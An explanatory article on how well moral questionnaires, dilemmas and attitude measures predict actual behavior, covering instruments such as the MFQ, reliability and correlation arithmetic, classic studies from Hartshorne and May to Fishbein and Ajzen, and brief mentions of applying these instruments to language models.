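# How well moral questionnaires and hypothetical dilemmas predict what people do, and what that implies for language models

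## What it means for a moral questionnaire to predict behavior

A moral questionnaire is a set of statements or questions that psychologists use to try to measure a person's moral values, traits or principles. A hypothetical dilemma describes a moral choice whose outcome affects nobody. Researchers use both to compare groups of people, such as liberals and conservatives, people in different countries, or moral philosophers and everyone else. In recent years they have also given them to language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it. Some people also want to know whether the answers predict behavior, for example whether a person who rates fairness as extremely important will split money fairly, or whether a model that condemns deception will avoid it.

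Moral psychology has mostly taken for granted that what people say about morality predicts what they do. In *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* (2022), van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus point out that theories of general moral values assume, openly or not, that such values help to explain behavior. They also cite a large review of the psychology of morality since 1940, which found that the vast majority of studies examined how people think about morality rather than how they behave. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) argues that self-reports from language models are easy to collect but useful only if they predict what the model later does.

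### The instruments

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) is based on the theory that human morality grows out of a few widely shared intuitions. *Mapping the Moral Domain* (Graham, Nosek and colleagues, 2011) presented it as a measure of five of them: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The commonly used version has 30 scored items in two halves. In one half, respondents rate from 0 to 5 how relevant considerations such as "Whether or not someone suffered emotionally" are when they decide whether something is right or wrong. In the other, they rate their agreement with statements such as "I am proud of my country's history", also on a six-point scale. Each foundation has six items, so each of the five scores runs from 0 to 30. Two extra items, including one about whether somebody was good at math, are used to catch inattentive respondents.

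The self-scorable *Moral Foundations Questionnaire*, which Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek wrote in 2008, lists the average scores of politically moderate Americans as 20.2 for care, 20.5 for fairness, 16.0 for loyalty, 16.5 for authority and 12.6 for purity. Scoring conventions vary, so these averages can't be compared directly with the scores in *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026), which applies a Norwegian translation to language models and uses a scale from 6 to 36.

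Hardly any of the questionnaire concerns what the respondent does. Only one of the 30 scored items asks the respondent to imagine a situation that calls for action, that of a soldier who disagrees with an order. Van den Berg and colleagues note that respondents never have to choose between the foundations and can rate every value as equally important, while real decisions often require choosing one value over another. Their example is a civil servant who puts fairness above loyalty. He will probably refuse to issue a friend a permit without due procedure, but if the friend and a stranger are drowning and he can save only one, he will not choose between them at random.

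Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) later introduced a successor, the MFQ-2, in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic populations). They dropped the relevance ratings, which had confused some researchers and lowered the scale's consistency, and split fairness into equality and proportionality. Most research on conduct, and much of the work on language models, still uses the older version.

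The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale measures how far people lean towards utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, counting everyone's equally. Kahane, Everett and colleagues developed it in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (2017), starting with 94 candidate statements, which eleven professional philosophers vetted, and ending with nine. Respondents rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five of the statements measure impartial beneficence, the willingness to promote everyone's good equally, even when this requires self-sacrifice. One of these statements is that people should feel obliged to donate a kidney to someone with kidney failure, since one kidney is enough to stay healthy. The other four measure instrumental harm, the acceptance of harming some people for the greater good. One of these is that it is sometimes morally necessary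 for innocent people to die as collateral damage if this saves more people overall.

Batteries of sacrificial dilemmas aim to measure instrumental harm through stories. A sacrificial dilemma is a choice between letting several people come to harm and harming fewer to prevent it. *Moral Decision-Making During COVID-19* used 14 of them, including the footbridge case, in which a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen and the only way to stop it is to push a very large stranger onto the tracks, killing him. Participants answer yes or no to whether they would push him. Yes is the consequentialist choice, because it harms the few to spare the many, and no is the deontological choice.

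Studies differ in the question they ask at the end of the story. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked whether the person in the story *should* act, on a seven-point scale. Kahane and colleagues asked how wrong the act would be. Someone can think the push is right and know that they could never do it, so there is no reason to expect answers to differently worded questions to relate to conduct in the same way.

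### Criterion, correlation and odds ratio

To check any of these instruments against conduct, a researcher needs a criterion, which is the observed behavior that the score should predict. Many studies instead use participants' reports of their own behavior, and van den Berg and colleagues warn that a broad self-report of this kind may only connect one part of a person's self-image with another. Predictive validity is the strength of the association between a test score and a criterion that researchers measure later.

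The usual measure of that strength is the correlation, r, which runs from -1 to 1. At 0, two measures have no straight-line relationship; at 1, they rise together exactly along a straight line. Kahane and colleagues found that the Oxford scale's measures of impartial beneficence and instrumental harm correlated at only r = .14 in 282 online participants, but at r = .75 in 81 people who work in moral philosophy. They also found that participants who scored higher on instrumental harm judged the sacrifice in three footbridge-type dilemmas less wrong (r = -.32). People sometimes have this last kind of evidence in mind when they call a moral scale "validated", but it is not evidence of predictive validity, because both measures are judgments made in the same sitting and neither records behavior.

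Correlations with behavior are even smaller. In the studies that van den Berg and colleagues reviewed, the statistically significant correlations between general moral values and specific behaviors were no higher than .2 to .3. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance (the spread in behavior between people) that the score accounts for, here 4 to 9%. Van den Berg and colleagues suspect that the real figure is lower, since studies that find nothing often stay unpublished.

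The binomial effect size display expresses a correlation as a difference in rates between two groups. Suppose 100 people come from the upper half of the test scores and 100 from the lower half, and half of all 200 perform the act. The display puts the rate at 50% plus half of r among high scorers and 50% minus half of r among low scorers. With r = .2, which explains 4% of the variance, 60 of the 100 high scorers act and 40 of the 100 low scorers do. Someone who uses the scores to guess who will act is right 60 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss. That improvement is useful to an insurer with a million customers but of very little use to a person deciding whether to trust one stranger.

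The display slightly overstates how well the test predicts behavior, because it treats the score as if it sorted people into just two kinds. If scores follow a bell curve and are split at the middle, r = .2 means that about 58 in 100 people in the upper half perform the act, against 42 in 100 in the lower half. If the act is rare and only 10% of people perform it, a correlation of .2 between which half people score in and whether they perform the act corresponds to 16 in 100 against 4 in 100.

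Studies with a yes-or-no outcome often report an odds ratio instead. The odds of an act are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so 60 in 100 means odds of 1.5 and 40 in 100 odds of about 0.67. The odds ratio is the factor by which the odds change when the predictor rises by one unit; here, going from the lower to the upper half multiplies them by 2.25. A value of 1 means no association. Two things trip readers up:

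- An odds ratio does not multiply the probability itself. A ratio of 1.5 lifts a 50% chance to 60%, and a 10% chance to only about 14%.
- Its size depends on the unit. A ratio of 1.5 per point on a seven-point scale compounds to more than 11 between the bottom of the scale and the top.

The same correlation can also go with different odds ratios. In the rare-act case above, 16 against 4, the odds ratio is about 4.6, twice that of the 60-against-40 case, although r is .2 in both.

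### Wrong about how many, or wrong about who

Questionnaire answers can mislead about behavior in two separate ways. One is a level difference, where the share of a group that says it would act differs from the share that does. The other is a failure of rank-order prediction, where people who score higher on the questionnaire are no more likely than others to act accordingly.

An invented example shows how they differ. In each of two towns, 100 people fill in an honesty questionnaire and say whether they would return a lost wallet. Some weeks later, each person finds a wallet that an experimenter dropped.

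| | Say they would return it | Return it | Returners among the 50 highest scorers | Returners among the 50 lowest scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 90 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Town B | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 |

In Town A, taking people's answers at face value would overestimate the share who returned a wallet by 40 percentage points, but everyone who returned one scored higher than everyone who kept one. In Town B, the answers predict the town's overall return rate exactly, but a person's score doesn't help predict whether that person returned a wallet.

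The correlation between what people say they will do and what they do doesn't measure the average gap between the two. Subtracting the same amount from everyone's actual behavior would leave r unchanged. If a study finds a correlation of .5 between stated and real generosity, people may have given as much as they said or a tenth of it. If a study finds that people behave worse than they predict, their predictions may or may not have ranked them correctly. Whether the level or the ranking matters depends on the use. A charity forecasting its total income needs the level and doesn't need to know who gives, while an employer choosing someone to look after the till needs the ranking. Similarly, a researcher comparing 25 language models on honesty needs their ranking, but a company that has already chosen its model needs to know how often it will mislead customers.

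### Noise in the test and noise in the act

A low correlation between a moral questionnaire and behavior may result from unreliable measurement rather than a weak link between moral values and conduct. Reliability, which ranges from 0 to 1, is how consistently a measure gives the same result when repeated. Researchers estimate it by giving a test twice and correlating the two sets of scores, or by checking how well the items within one scale agree with each other (internal consistency).

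Moral questionnaires and dilemmas are tolerably reliable. In a sample of 840 Americans and Indians, Atari and colleagues found internal consistencies for the MFQ from .64 (fairness) to .86 (purity). *People Who Identify with All of Humanity* reports internal consistencies of .79 and .86 for the two parts of a Chinese version of the Oxford scale. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite two teams that retested people on the MFQ. One found correlations of .68 to .82 for its foundations, and the other found .46 to .75. In their own study, 288 people judged the same six sacrificial dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart, with only the characters' names changed. The correlation between the two judgments of a dilemma ranged from .55 to .74 and averaged .66. In a typical dilemma, 14% of participants moved from one side of the scale to the other.

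Language models are easy to retest, but it is less clear what counts as the same test. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) had each model answer the MFQ's 30 questions ten times. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) gave the same models the MFQ in six languages and got visibly different profiles across languages, so it treats the results only as a supplementary diagnostic.

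A single act is a much noisier measure than a scale. Whether somebody returns a wallet depends on their moral outlook, but also on whether they are late for a train, whether anyone is watching and whether they noticed the name inside. This literature has little direct evidence on how repeatable moral acts are, but findings from neighboring fields are consistent with this. *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* cites a large preregistered study in which behavioral measures of impulsivity had lower retest reliability than questionnaires. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* gives a likely reason, which is that a questionnaire captures how a person typically behaves, while a task records a single performance.

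Noise in either measure pulls the observed correlation towards zero. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks*, which credits the British psychologist Charles Spearman with first describing the effect, demonstrates it on real data. Its authors took pairs of tasks, threw away part of the data so as to lower the reliability of each, recomputed the correlation, and did this a thousand times; the less reliable the measures, the further the average correlation fell below the true one. The size of the loss follows from a short formula:

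observed r = true r × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the criterion)

The "true r" is the correlation the two measures would have if neither contained random error. A correlation is the covariance of two measures, the extent to which they vary together, divided by the product of their standard deviations. Unrelated random errors add nothing to the covariance but increase both standard deviations, so they shrink the correlation. Reliability is the share of a measure's variance that is not error, and taking the square root converts variances to standard deviations. The derivation assumes that the errors are unrelated. If participants report their own conduct right after filling in the questionnaire, a wish to look good can distort both measures in the same direction, and the observed r may then be too high.

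If a moral trait and the tendency to act on it correlate at .6, that is a strong link by the standards of psychology. But if the scale has a reliability of .8 and the single act has a reliability of .2, the observed correlation is .6 multiplied by the square root of .8 × .2, or .24. In the binomial display, a correlation of .6 appears as 80 against 20, and one of .24 as 62 against 38.

If a single act has reliability .2 and the questionnaire has the usual reliability of .8, the observed r can be no more than .4, even if the trait completely determines the tendency to act that way. Improving the questionnaire would hardly help, since a reliability of 1 would raise the observed r only from .24 to about .27. Measuring behavior as reliably as the questionnaire measures the trait would double r from .24 to .48, which is why some researchers average over many acts instead of recording one.

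Researchers can run the formula backwards to estimate the true correlation. With the reliabilities just assumed, an observed r of .2 implies a true r of .5. The implied true r would be 1 if the act's reliability were .05, and .22 if it were 1. A researcher who is free to guess the act's reliability can therefore make nearly any questionnaire look predictive, so the correction is only as good as the measurement of that reliability.

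Correcting for unreliable measurement sometimes raises a correlation very little. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared language models' descriptions of their own habits with 151 people's ratings of the models' actual replies, and found an average correlation of .09. After correction for the unreliability of the ratings, the correlations for four of the five traits were still near zero. Verbosity was a partial exception, at r = .40, or 71% of the highest value that the noise in the data allowed.

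## Stated attitudes against observed conduct, 1928 to 1969

When psychologists first compared what people said with what they did, most expected the two to agree, and some defined attitudes in ways that assumed this agreement. The 1931 textbook *Experimental Social Psychology* described attitudes as dispositions "toward certain acts" that a person can put into words. *Topical Summaries of Current Literature*, an early survey of writing on social attitudes, lists others who went further, including the sociologists Park and Burgess, who thought of an attitude as a pattern of behavior. If they were right, researchers could use a questionnaire to study honesty without observing behavior. Testing that assumption still required observation, and the first large attempt involved schoolchildren.

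### How Hartshorne and May tested for deceit

American schools of the 1920s put a lot of effort into character education, lessons intended to instil virtues such as honesty. Most of the educators involved assumed that a child who learned honesty in the classroom would be honest elsewhere. The psychologist Mark May doubted this. In 1924 he and Hugh Hartshorne, a professor of religious education, took charge of the Character Education Inquiry at Teachers College, Columbia University. They published its first volume, *Studies in Deceit*, in 1928.

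According to Fairchild's (2006) dissertation on the Inquiry, its work on deceit tested 10,865 pupils for an average of four hours each. They came from 23 populations, including a suburb with very rich and very poor families, a village school, an orphanage, a crowded city district of recent immigrants and several private schools.

Hartshorne and May wanted their tests to look like ordinary parts of a child's day, to arouse no suspicion and to show how much each child had cheated. They set ten such requirements and admitted that no technique met them all. One early idea was to hand out two slightly different versions of a test, so that anyone who copied from a neighbor would copy wrong answers. They abandoned this idea because, even with a seating plan, they couldn't be sure who had copied.

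The duplicating technique worked better. Pupils took a test, such as a vocabulary test of 120 words, and the researchers made an exact record of every paper. In a later lesson they returned the papers unmarked with an answer key and asked the children to mark their own work without supervision. By comparing each paper with their record, they could see which answers a child had changed or added.

Other tests detected cheating by setting tasks that children were very unlikely to complete honestly. In one, children had to solve a wooden puzzle with their eyes closed, and the researchers put the chance of doing it three times in a row without peeping at 1 in 4,096. To test for stealing, they gave each child a box of puzzles containing a dime that seemed to belong to a puzzle the children weren't asked to solve. Numbers on the boxes matched the seating plan, so the researchers knew which children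 had taken the dime.

The whole battery of tests gave children 22 chances to cheat in class, four in athletic contests, two in party games and one in schoolwork done at home. It also gave them two chances to steal money and one to steal small articles. They also answered 46 questions that they might answer falsely, some about whether they had cheated on the other tests.

### Honesty as a set of separate habits

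Children who were honest in one of these situations were often dishonest in another. The correlations between single tests were low, and Macmillan's *The Social–Cognitive Approach*, a textbook chapter, reports that knowing whether a child had cheated on a test barely helped predict whether the child would steal money. Hartshorne and May concluded that neither honesty nor deceit is a unified trait. Their doctrine of specificity holds that a child's conduct depends on the situation, on what the child has learned in similar situations, and on how aware the child is of what the behavior implies.

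The situation affected how much pupils cheated. Time magazine reported on a series of May's tests of 245 pupils at a Manhattan public school, in which only 3% cheated when teachers watched so closely that cheating was practically impossible. But low correlations between single tests don't prove that children have no general tendency to be honest. If such a tendency accounted for 20% of the variance in every test and the rest were specific to each occasion, any two tests would correlate at only .2. Psychologists argued about this into the 1960s, and later researchers reanalyzed the data by averaging over many tests.

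Some of the Inquiry's other results also fit poorly with a purely situational account. For example, Fairchild cites the findings that more intelligent children deceived less and that deception ran in families about as strongly as eye color. These findings suggest that some differences between children persisted across tests, although intelligent children also have less need to cheat on a vocabulary test.

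### Knowing what is right and doing it

The Inquiry also compared children's conduct with their answers about right and wrong. *Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong* (Hartshorne and May, 1927) describes 13 paper tests. In one, Duties, children had to say whether it is your duty to tell the teacher if you received a higher grade than you deserved. In another, Comprehensions, they had to say what they would do on seeing a classmate cheat. Hartshorne and May at first also asked what would be the *best* thing to do, but dropped that question because the children almost invariably ticked the same answer to both. The children's answers about what they would do were therefore hardly forecasts of their conduct.

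A third test, Provocations, presented short stories and asked whether what the child in each did was right, wrong, or wrong but excusable. In one story, a boy knocked down a bully who had hit a smaller child, and 85% of one sixth-grade class and 45% of a class of graduate students called this right. Hartshorne and May gave full marks only to children who called it wrong, because they scored answers against their own reading of the great moral ideals. A low score could mean that a child knew little about morality or that the child disagreed with them.

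In another story, John cheats on a test to help his class win a contest. Of the 358 children whose answers the researchers could match with their results on the cheating tests, 14 said that John had done right, and 13 of them had also cheated. But disapproval did not predict honesty. Of the 299 children who called John's cheating wrong, 72% had cheated too, the same share as among all 358.

The researchers then tried to build a better test from their existing questions. They compared 25 of the most deceptive children with 25 who had not cheated on any of ten tests, and picked out the questions that the two groups had answered differently. The groups' scores on those questions were far apart. This proved little, because the researchers had chosen the questions for that reason, and because the honest children went to a private school while the dishonest ones lived in an institution for children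 from broken homes. So they tried the same questions on the 25 most honest and 25 least honest of 500 children from one suburb. The gap in moral knowledge shrank to 2.7 times its standard error (the uncertainty that comes from chance), below the three they required, although the gap in cheating on one type of test was twelve times its standard error.

Correlations for whole samples were also small. The table shows how seven of the tests correlated with one kind of cheating, the illegitimate use of an answer sheet. A minus sign means that children with more moral knowledge tended to cheat less. The middle column gives the correlations corrected for unreliable measurement.

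| Moral knowledge test | r across children | Corrected r across children | r across classroom averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | -.04 | -.05 | +.28 |
| Duties | -.25 | -.32 | -.35 |
| Comprehensions | -.18 | -.24 | -.80 |
| Provocations | -.15 | -.20 | -.53 |
| Principles | -.26 | -.36 | -.49 |
| Applications | -.40 | -.52 | -.49 |
| Vocabulary | -.15 | -.18 | -.51 |

Moral knowledge was only weakly correlated with a second kind of cheating, in which pupils added to their own scores on a speed test (+.03 to -.18 across children). It was somewhat more closely related to helpfulness in class projects (.12 to .45), but teachers estimated helpfulness and may have rated clever pupils higher because they thought well of them.

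Hartshorne and May called the relation between an individual's moral knowledge and conduct "nearly negligible". This understates it a little, because most of the correlations in the first column are as large as those that van den Berg and colleagues found almost a century later between general moral values and specific behaviors. But intelligence may explain some of the association, since more intelligent children scored higher on the knowledge tests and cheated less.

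The last column shows a more surprising result. Classes with higher average scores on moral knowledge cheated less, and the relation was often several times as strong as among individual children. Averaging alone doesn't explain this. If children were assigned to classes at random, the class averages would correlate about as strongly as the individual scores, because averaging shrinks the real differences along with the noise, so these classes must have differed systematically. Intelligence was part of the reason. Holding it constant weakened the correlation from -.51 to -.05 for Vocabulary and from -.53 to -.20 for Provocations, but only from -.80 to -.73 for Comprehensions. Each figure rests on between 8 and 18 classrooms, and the researchers described the adjusted ones as highly unreliable.

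They explained this by proposing that a teacher, a school or a tradition within the group can improve both what children say and what they do, without the two being connected in any single child's mind. If so, a school's average score could be a reasonable guide to how much its pupils cheat but almost no help in predicting which of them do.

### LaPiere's hotels and restaurants

In the early 1930s Richard LaPiere, a sociologist at Stanford, traveled across the United States with a Chinese couple. Prejudice against Asians was common, so he expected hotels and restaurants to turn the couple away often. Only one of the 251 establishments they visited did. Six months later he wrote to all of them to ask whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 (92%) said they would not. LaPiere published the results in 1934.

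Missing replies can't explain the gap between stated and actual refusals. About half of the establishments never answered, and those that did may have been the more hostile half. But even if all the others had said yes, the stated refusal rate would still be 47% (118 of 251), against an actual rate of 0.4%.

Two other flaws matter more. First, LaPiere didn't know who had answered his letter. An owner may have written the reply when a clerk or waitress had dealt with the couple. Second, he had asked about an entire category of people, whereas the staff had met two particular guests, accompanied by a white American, who were standing in front of them and ready to pay. Refusing by letter is easy, but refusing at the front desk means an awkward scene and a lost sale in the middle of the Depression. A mildly prejudiced owner might well refuse by letter and accept the couple in person without any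 change of mind.

The study is an unusual example of a level difference, because people's conduct was better than their answers. It can't show whether the establishments with more hostile answers were more likely to refuse, because almost none refused. Suppose the one establishment that refused the couple was among the 118 that later said they would refuse. Its answer would have matched its conduct, but the correlation between answers and conduct across the 128 that replied would be only about .03, because 117 others gave the same answer and let the couple in. If the establishment that refused was among those that didn't reply, no correlation could be calculated, because all 128 that replied had let the couple in.

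Later writers have usually cited LaPiere as proof that attitudes don't govern behavior. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, call this a misinterpretation. For LaPiere, an attitude was a tendency to act in a certain way, so the gap he found was between people's true attitudes and what a questionnaire measures. On this reading, he was criticizing questionnaires, not the concept of an attitude. *The Seminal Contribution of Richard LaPiere's Attitudes vs Actions (1934) Research Study* (2010) describes the study as impossible to replicate today but credits it with opening up social psychology to field research.

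### Corey's students

Stephen Corey's *Professed Attitudes and Actual Behavior* (1937) avoided LaPiere's main problems by measuring the attitudes and conduct of the same people. Corey asked college students for their opinions about cheating in examinations. Over the following weeks he gave them tests, scored the papers secretly and then let the students score their own. He used the difference between the two scores as his measure of cheating, much as in the duplicating technique.

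Corey found a correlation close to zero between students' attitudes toward cheating and how much they cheated. Unlike LaPiere's result, this is a failure of rank-order prediction, since the students who condemned cheating most strongly cheated about as much as the others. Corey concluded that how well a student had prepared mattered much more than the student's stated opinions.

That finding also points to a weakness in Corey's measure of cheating. A student who got every answer right couldn't raise his score, whatever his morals, while a badly prepared student faced a real temptation. The measure therefore mixed willingness to cheat with the need to. If Corey had compared students who did equally badly, attitudes might have predicted cheating a little better, though the effect would have to be very strong to hide a close relationship completely.

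### Wicker's review and Mischel's ceiling

Allan Wicker (1969) reviewed 42 studies comparing attitudes with behavior, on subjects including black people and other ethnic groups, jobs and breastfeeding. According to a textbook chapter from Kendall Hunt, the correlations ranged from close to zero to .60. Wicker noted that they rarely exceeded .30 and concluded that attitudes are much more likely to be unrelated or only slightly related to behavior than closely related to it. He suggested that psychologists might have to give up the concept of attitude if they couldn't show that attitudes and behavior were consistent.

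In the binomial display, a correlation of .30 corresponds to success rates of 65 and 35 percent. So Wicker's verdict was harsh but not unreasonable, given how much social scientists had expected. The weakness of his review is that he summarized the studies narratively, without averaging their results or working out why they differed. The correlations ranged from about zero to .60, which suggests that attitudes predict behavior quite well under some conditions, but Wicker didn't identify those conditions in his general conclusion.

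Walter Mischel had come to a similar conclusion about personality traits a year earlier, in *Personality and Assessment* (1968). He argued that trait questionnaires seldom correlate with actual behavior above about .30, and this figure became known as a ceiling on what traits can predict. Part of his evidence was Hartshorne and May's work on schoolchildren. Mischel later wrote that research since theirs had assumed that people keep the same rank order across situations, so that the most conscientious child in one setting would be the most conscientious in the next. The evidence mostly contradicted this assumption. According to W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, psychologists who sided with him, known as situationists, held that traits are severely limited as predictors of behavior. Mischel's own view was less sweeping than his reputation suggests. He thought that researchers had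 been looking for the coherence of personality in the wrong places, and he spent much of his later career looking for it in how a person's behavior varies from one situation to another.

### What psychologists believed by 1970

By 1970 many social psychologists doubted that attitudes had much influence on conduct, and many personality psychologists had the same doubt about traits. Both groups tended to explain conduct by the situation. The evidence justified only the narrower conclusion that answers to a general question usually predict a single act poorly. It didn't show that what people say about right and wrong has nothing to do with what they do.

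Neither LaPiere nor Corey asked people about the specific act they observed. LaPiere asked about a whole ethnic category and Corey about cheating in general, and *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (2021) attributes the early failures to this kind of mismatch. Hartshorne and May observed each child in many situations, but they relied on the low correlations between single tests to conclude that honesty isn't a trait. None of these researchers gave people the same moral choice both as a story and with real stakes. In the early 1970s, attitude researchers began to investigate why the correlations in Wicker's review were so low, starting with the wording of the questions.

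## When attitudes do predict behavior: findings from 1974 to 2006

In the early 1970s the social psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen tried to work out why the correlations in Wicker's review were so low. Most of the studies in the review compared a broad attitude with a single act, usually one that was easy to observe and sometimes only remotely related to the attitude. In one experiment, researchers measured white participants' attitudes toward black people, then had them watch a black or white person sign a petition for longer library hours or refuse to. The researchers expected the attitudes to predict who would sign. But people have many reasons for signing such a petition, so even strong prejudice might have little effect on whether they did.

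### One attitude and a hundred acts

*The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, a chapter by Fishbein, Ajzen and two colleagues, describes two people who think equally well of their church. One donates money and the other volunteers. A researcher who records only donations will wrongly conclude that the volunteer's attitude has no effect. L. L. Thurstone, who developed an early technique for measuring attitudes, made much the same point in 1931, but most researchers went on measuring one act per study.

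Fishbein and Ajzen (1974) gave participants several scales of attitudes toward religion and asked them which of 100 religious behaviors they performed. The scales typically predicted individual behaviors poorly, but they correlated at .61 to .71 with an index of all 100. When Ostrom (1969) used attitudes toward the church to predict single behaviors such as attending services, giving money and meditating, the median correlation was .19.

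Participants in the 1974 study reported their own behavior, so a wish to look devout could inflate both measures, and adding up 100 answers doesn't remove that bias. A study by Sivacek and Crano (1982) is more convincing because the researchers recorded most of the behavior themselves. They asked students their opinion of a proposed exam required for graduation. They then noted whether each student signed a petition against it, whether the student volunteered to help the campaign, and how many hours the student pledged. Attitudes correlated at .34 to .43 with each measure and at .60 with a scale combining all three.

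### Matching the question to the act

A researcher who wants to predict one act can change the attitude question instead of measuring more acts. Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, described acts by four elements: the action, the target, the situation (which they called the context) and the time. Someone might enroll (action) in a continuing education course (target) at the local community college (situation) the next time the college offers it (time). An attitude measure is compatible with an act if it specifies the same elements at the same level of generality. Sometimes this means asking a broader question. If a researcher wants to know whether people will enroll anywhere in the next 12 months, the question shouldn't mention the local college.

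Corey's study of cheating shows what a compatible question would look like. Over several weeks, he checked whether students overstated their scores when marking their own tests. The table compares two questions a researcher might ask in such a study. Neither uses Corey's wording.

| Element | General question: "Is it wrong to cheat in examinations?" | Matched question: "Over the next five weeks you will mark your own tests in this course. How good or bad would it be for you to add points to your score?" |
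|---|---|---|
| Action | Cheating of any kind | Adding points |
| Target | Examinations in general | Your own tests in this course |
| Situation | Not specified | Marking them yourself |
| Time | Not specified | The next five weeks |

A student can sincerely answer that cheating is wrong and still think an extra point on a minor class test hardly counts. A question matched to that situation lets the student say so, which a general question about cheating does not.

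Ajzen and Fishbein reviewed the existing research and found strong relations between attitudes and behavior only where the two measures matched in at least the target and the action. Where the measures didn't match, the correlations were very low and usually not significant. Across studies, the degree of match correlated at .83 with the strength of the relation between attitude and behavior. That figure needs some caution because Ajzen and Fishbein judged how well the measures matched after the results had been published.

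Better evidence comes from experiments that varied only how specific the attitude question was. Kraus (1995) found eight of them. On average, attitudes toward the specific behavior correlated with it at .54, and general attitudes correlated with the same behavior at .13. In the binomial display, a correlation of .54 corresponds to 77% of people with favorable attitudes performing the behavior, against 23% of those with unfavorable attitudes. A correlation of .13 corresponds to roughly 57% against 43%.

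Individual studies with matched questions found correlations of a similar size:

- Women's attitudes toward breastfeeding, measured late in pregnancy, correlated at .67 with how they reported feeding their babies in the first six weeks (Manstead and colleagues, 1983).
- Attitudes toward exercising for at least 20 minutes, three times a week, for the next two weeks correlated at .53 with whether people reported doing so (Terry and O'Leary, 1995).
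- Attitudes toward using four illegal drugs over the next six months correlated at .35 to .58 with reported use (McMillan and Conner, 2003).

Even a question about the right kind of behavior can be too broad. Kerner and Grossman (1998) asked managers in a fitness program whether they intended to exercise in the next 12 months. Their answers correlated at only .21 with how often they did the particular exercise the program had prescribed, such as climbing stairs. Range restriction may also have lowered this correlation, since people who have joined a fitness program probably differ less in their intention to exercise than the general public does.

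In a large meta-analysis, Eckes and Six (1994) found that attitudes toward behaviors correlated more strongly with behavior than general attitudes toward objects did in studies that measured both. The result was reversed when they compared different studies, which seems to contradict the principle. The comparison within studies is more trustworthy, because studies that use different kinds of questions also tend to differ in their subject, their participants and how they measure behavior.

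The more closely a question matches a particular act, the more it resembles asking people to predict their own behavior and the less useful it is for predicting anything else. This limitation matters particularly for moral questionnaires. A perfectly matched question about adding points to a class test might be useless for predicting theft, and it might also change the behavior by alerting students that somebody is interested in their marking. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, by contrast, asks people to rate how relevant unfairness is to right and wrong, without specifying an action, situation or time. By the compatibility principle, such a rating should predict single acts weakly and broad patterns of conduct better.

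### What averaging over many acts does

Attitudes predicted the index of 100 religious behaviors partly because the index was more reliable than any single behavior. The personality psychologist Seymour Epstein made the same argument about behavior in general. *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational* credits him with showing in 1979 that, for several kinds of responses, averaging over more occasions increases reliability.

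The Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the increase:

reliability of the average of n acts = (n × r₁) / (1 + (n − 1) × r₁)

Here r₁ is the reliability of a single act. The formula follows from the definition of reliability as the share of variance that isn't error. If a single act has a reliability of .2, then 20% of the variance between people comes from a lasting tendency and 80% from accidents of the occasion. Averaging ten acts leaves the part due to the tendency at 20, because each person has the same tendency every time, but cuts the accidental part from 80 to 8, because unrelated accidents partly cancel. The tendency now accounts for 20 parts out of 28, so the average has a reliability of .71.

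Suppose again that a moral trait correlates at .6 with the tendency to act on it, and that the questionnaire has a reliability of .8. The table shows the expected correlation between questionnaire scores and the average of a given number of acts.

| Number of acts averaged | Reliability of the average | Expected correlation with the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .20 | .24 |
| 2 | .33 | .31 |
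| 5 | .56 | .40 |
| 10 | .71 | .45 |
| 100 | .96 | .53 |

Increasing the number of acts from one to ten raises the correlation by about .21, and the next ninety acts add only about .07. No number of acts could raise it above .54, because the questionnaire itself contains error.

This arithmetic also explains how an attitude can correlate at about .66 with an index of 100 behaviors but predict hardly any of them well individually. If the behaviors correlate with each other at only .05 on average, the attitude's average correlation with a single behavior would be about .16.

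Averaging doesn't make any single act easier to predict. In the table's example, the questionnaire correlates at .45 with a person's average conduct over ten occasions, but still at .24 with what the person does on the eleventh. Averaging can therefore help a school that wants to know which pupils tend to cheat over a year, but not a teacher who wants to know whether one pupil will cheat tomorrow.

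The formula assumes that all the acts reflect the same tendency equally and that the other influences on each act are unrelated. The second assumption often fails when researchers observe the same act ten times. A boy who spells badly has a reason to cheat on every spelling test, so averaging his behavior over ten of them measures his cheating on spelling tests very reliably but doesn't necessarily measure his honesty. In a separate paper on research methods, Epstein argued that single items of behavior tend to be too unreliable and too narrow to measure broad traits, but he warned that inappropriate averaging can reduce both reliability and validity. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* argues that one act can't capture discrimination against mentally ill people, however reliably researchers measure it, so they need to observe several different kinds of act.

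Averaging also led later researchers to reinterpret the honesty tests of 1928. If two single tests correlate at .2, the averages of two sets of ten such tests should correlate at about .71, so the general tendency to be honest that Hartshorne and May rejected could be clear over many tests. It would still be a poor predictor of whether a particular child takes a dime in a single test.

Unreliable measures of behavior may not fully explain weak correlations. In *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, Dang, King and Inzlicht (2020) attribute weak correlations between questionnaires and laboratory tasks meant to measure the same trait to the poor reliability of many tasks and to the different processes by which people respond to the two kinds of measure. People filling in a questionnaire think back over everyday life, while people doing a task react to a situation that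 an experimenter has set up. Adding trials can make a task more reliable but doesn't remove this difference. If a questionnaire still correlates weakly with a task that hundreds of trials have made reliable, the two probably measure different things.

### Average correlations across studies

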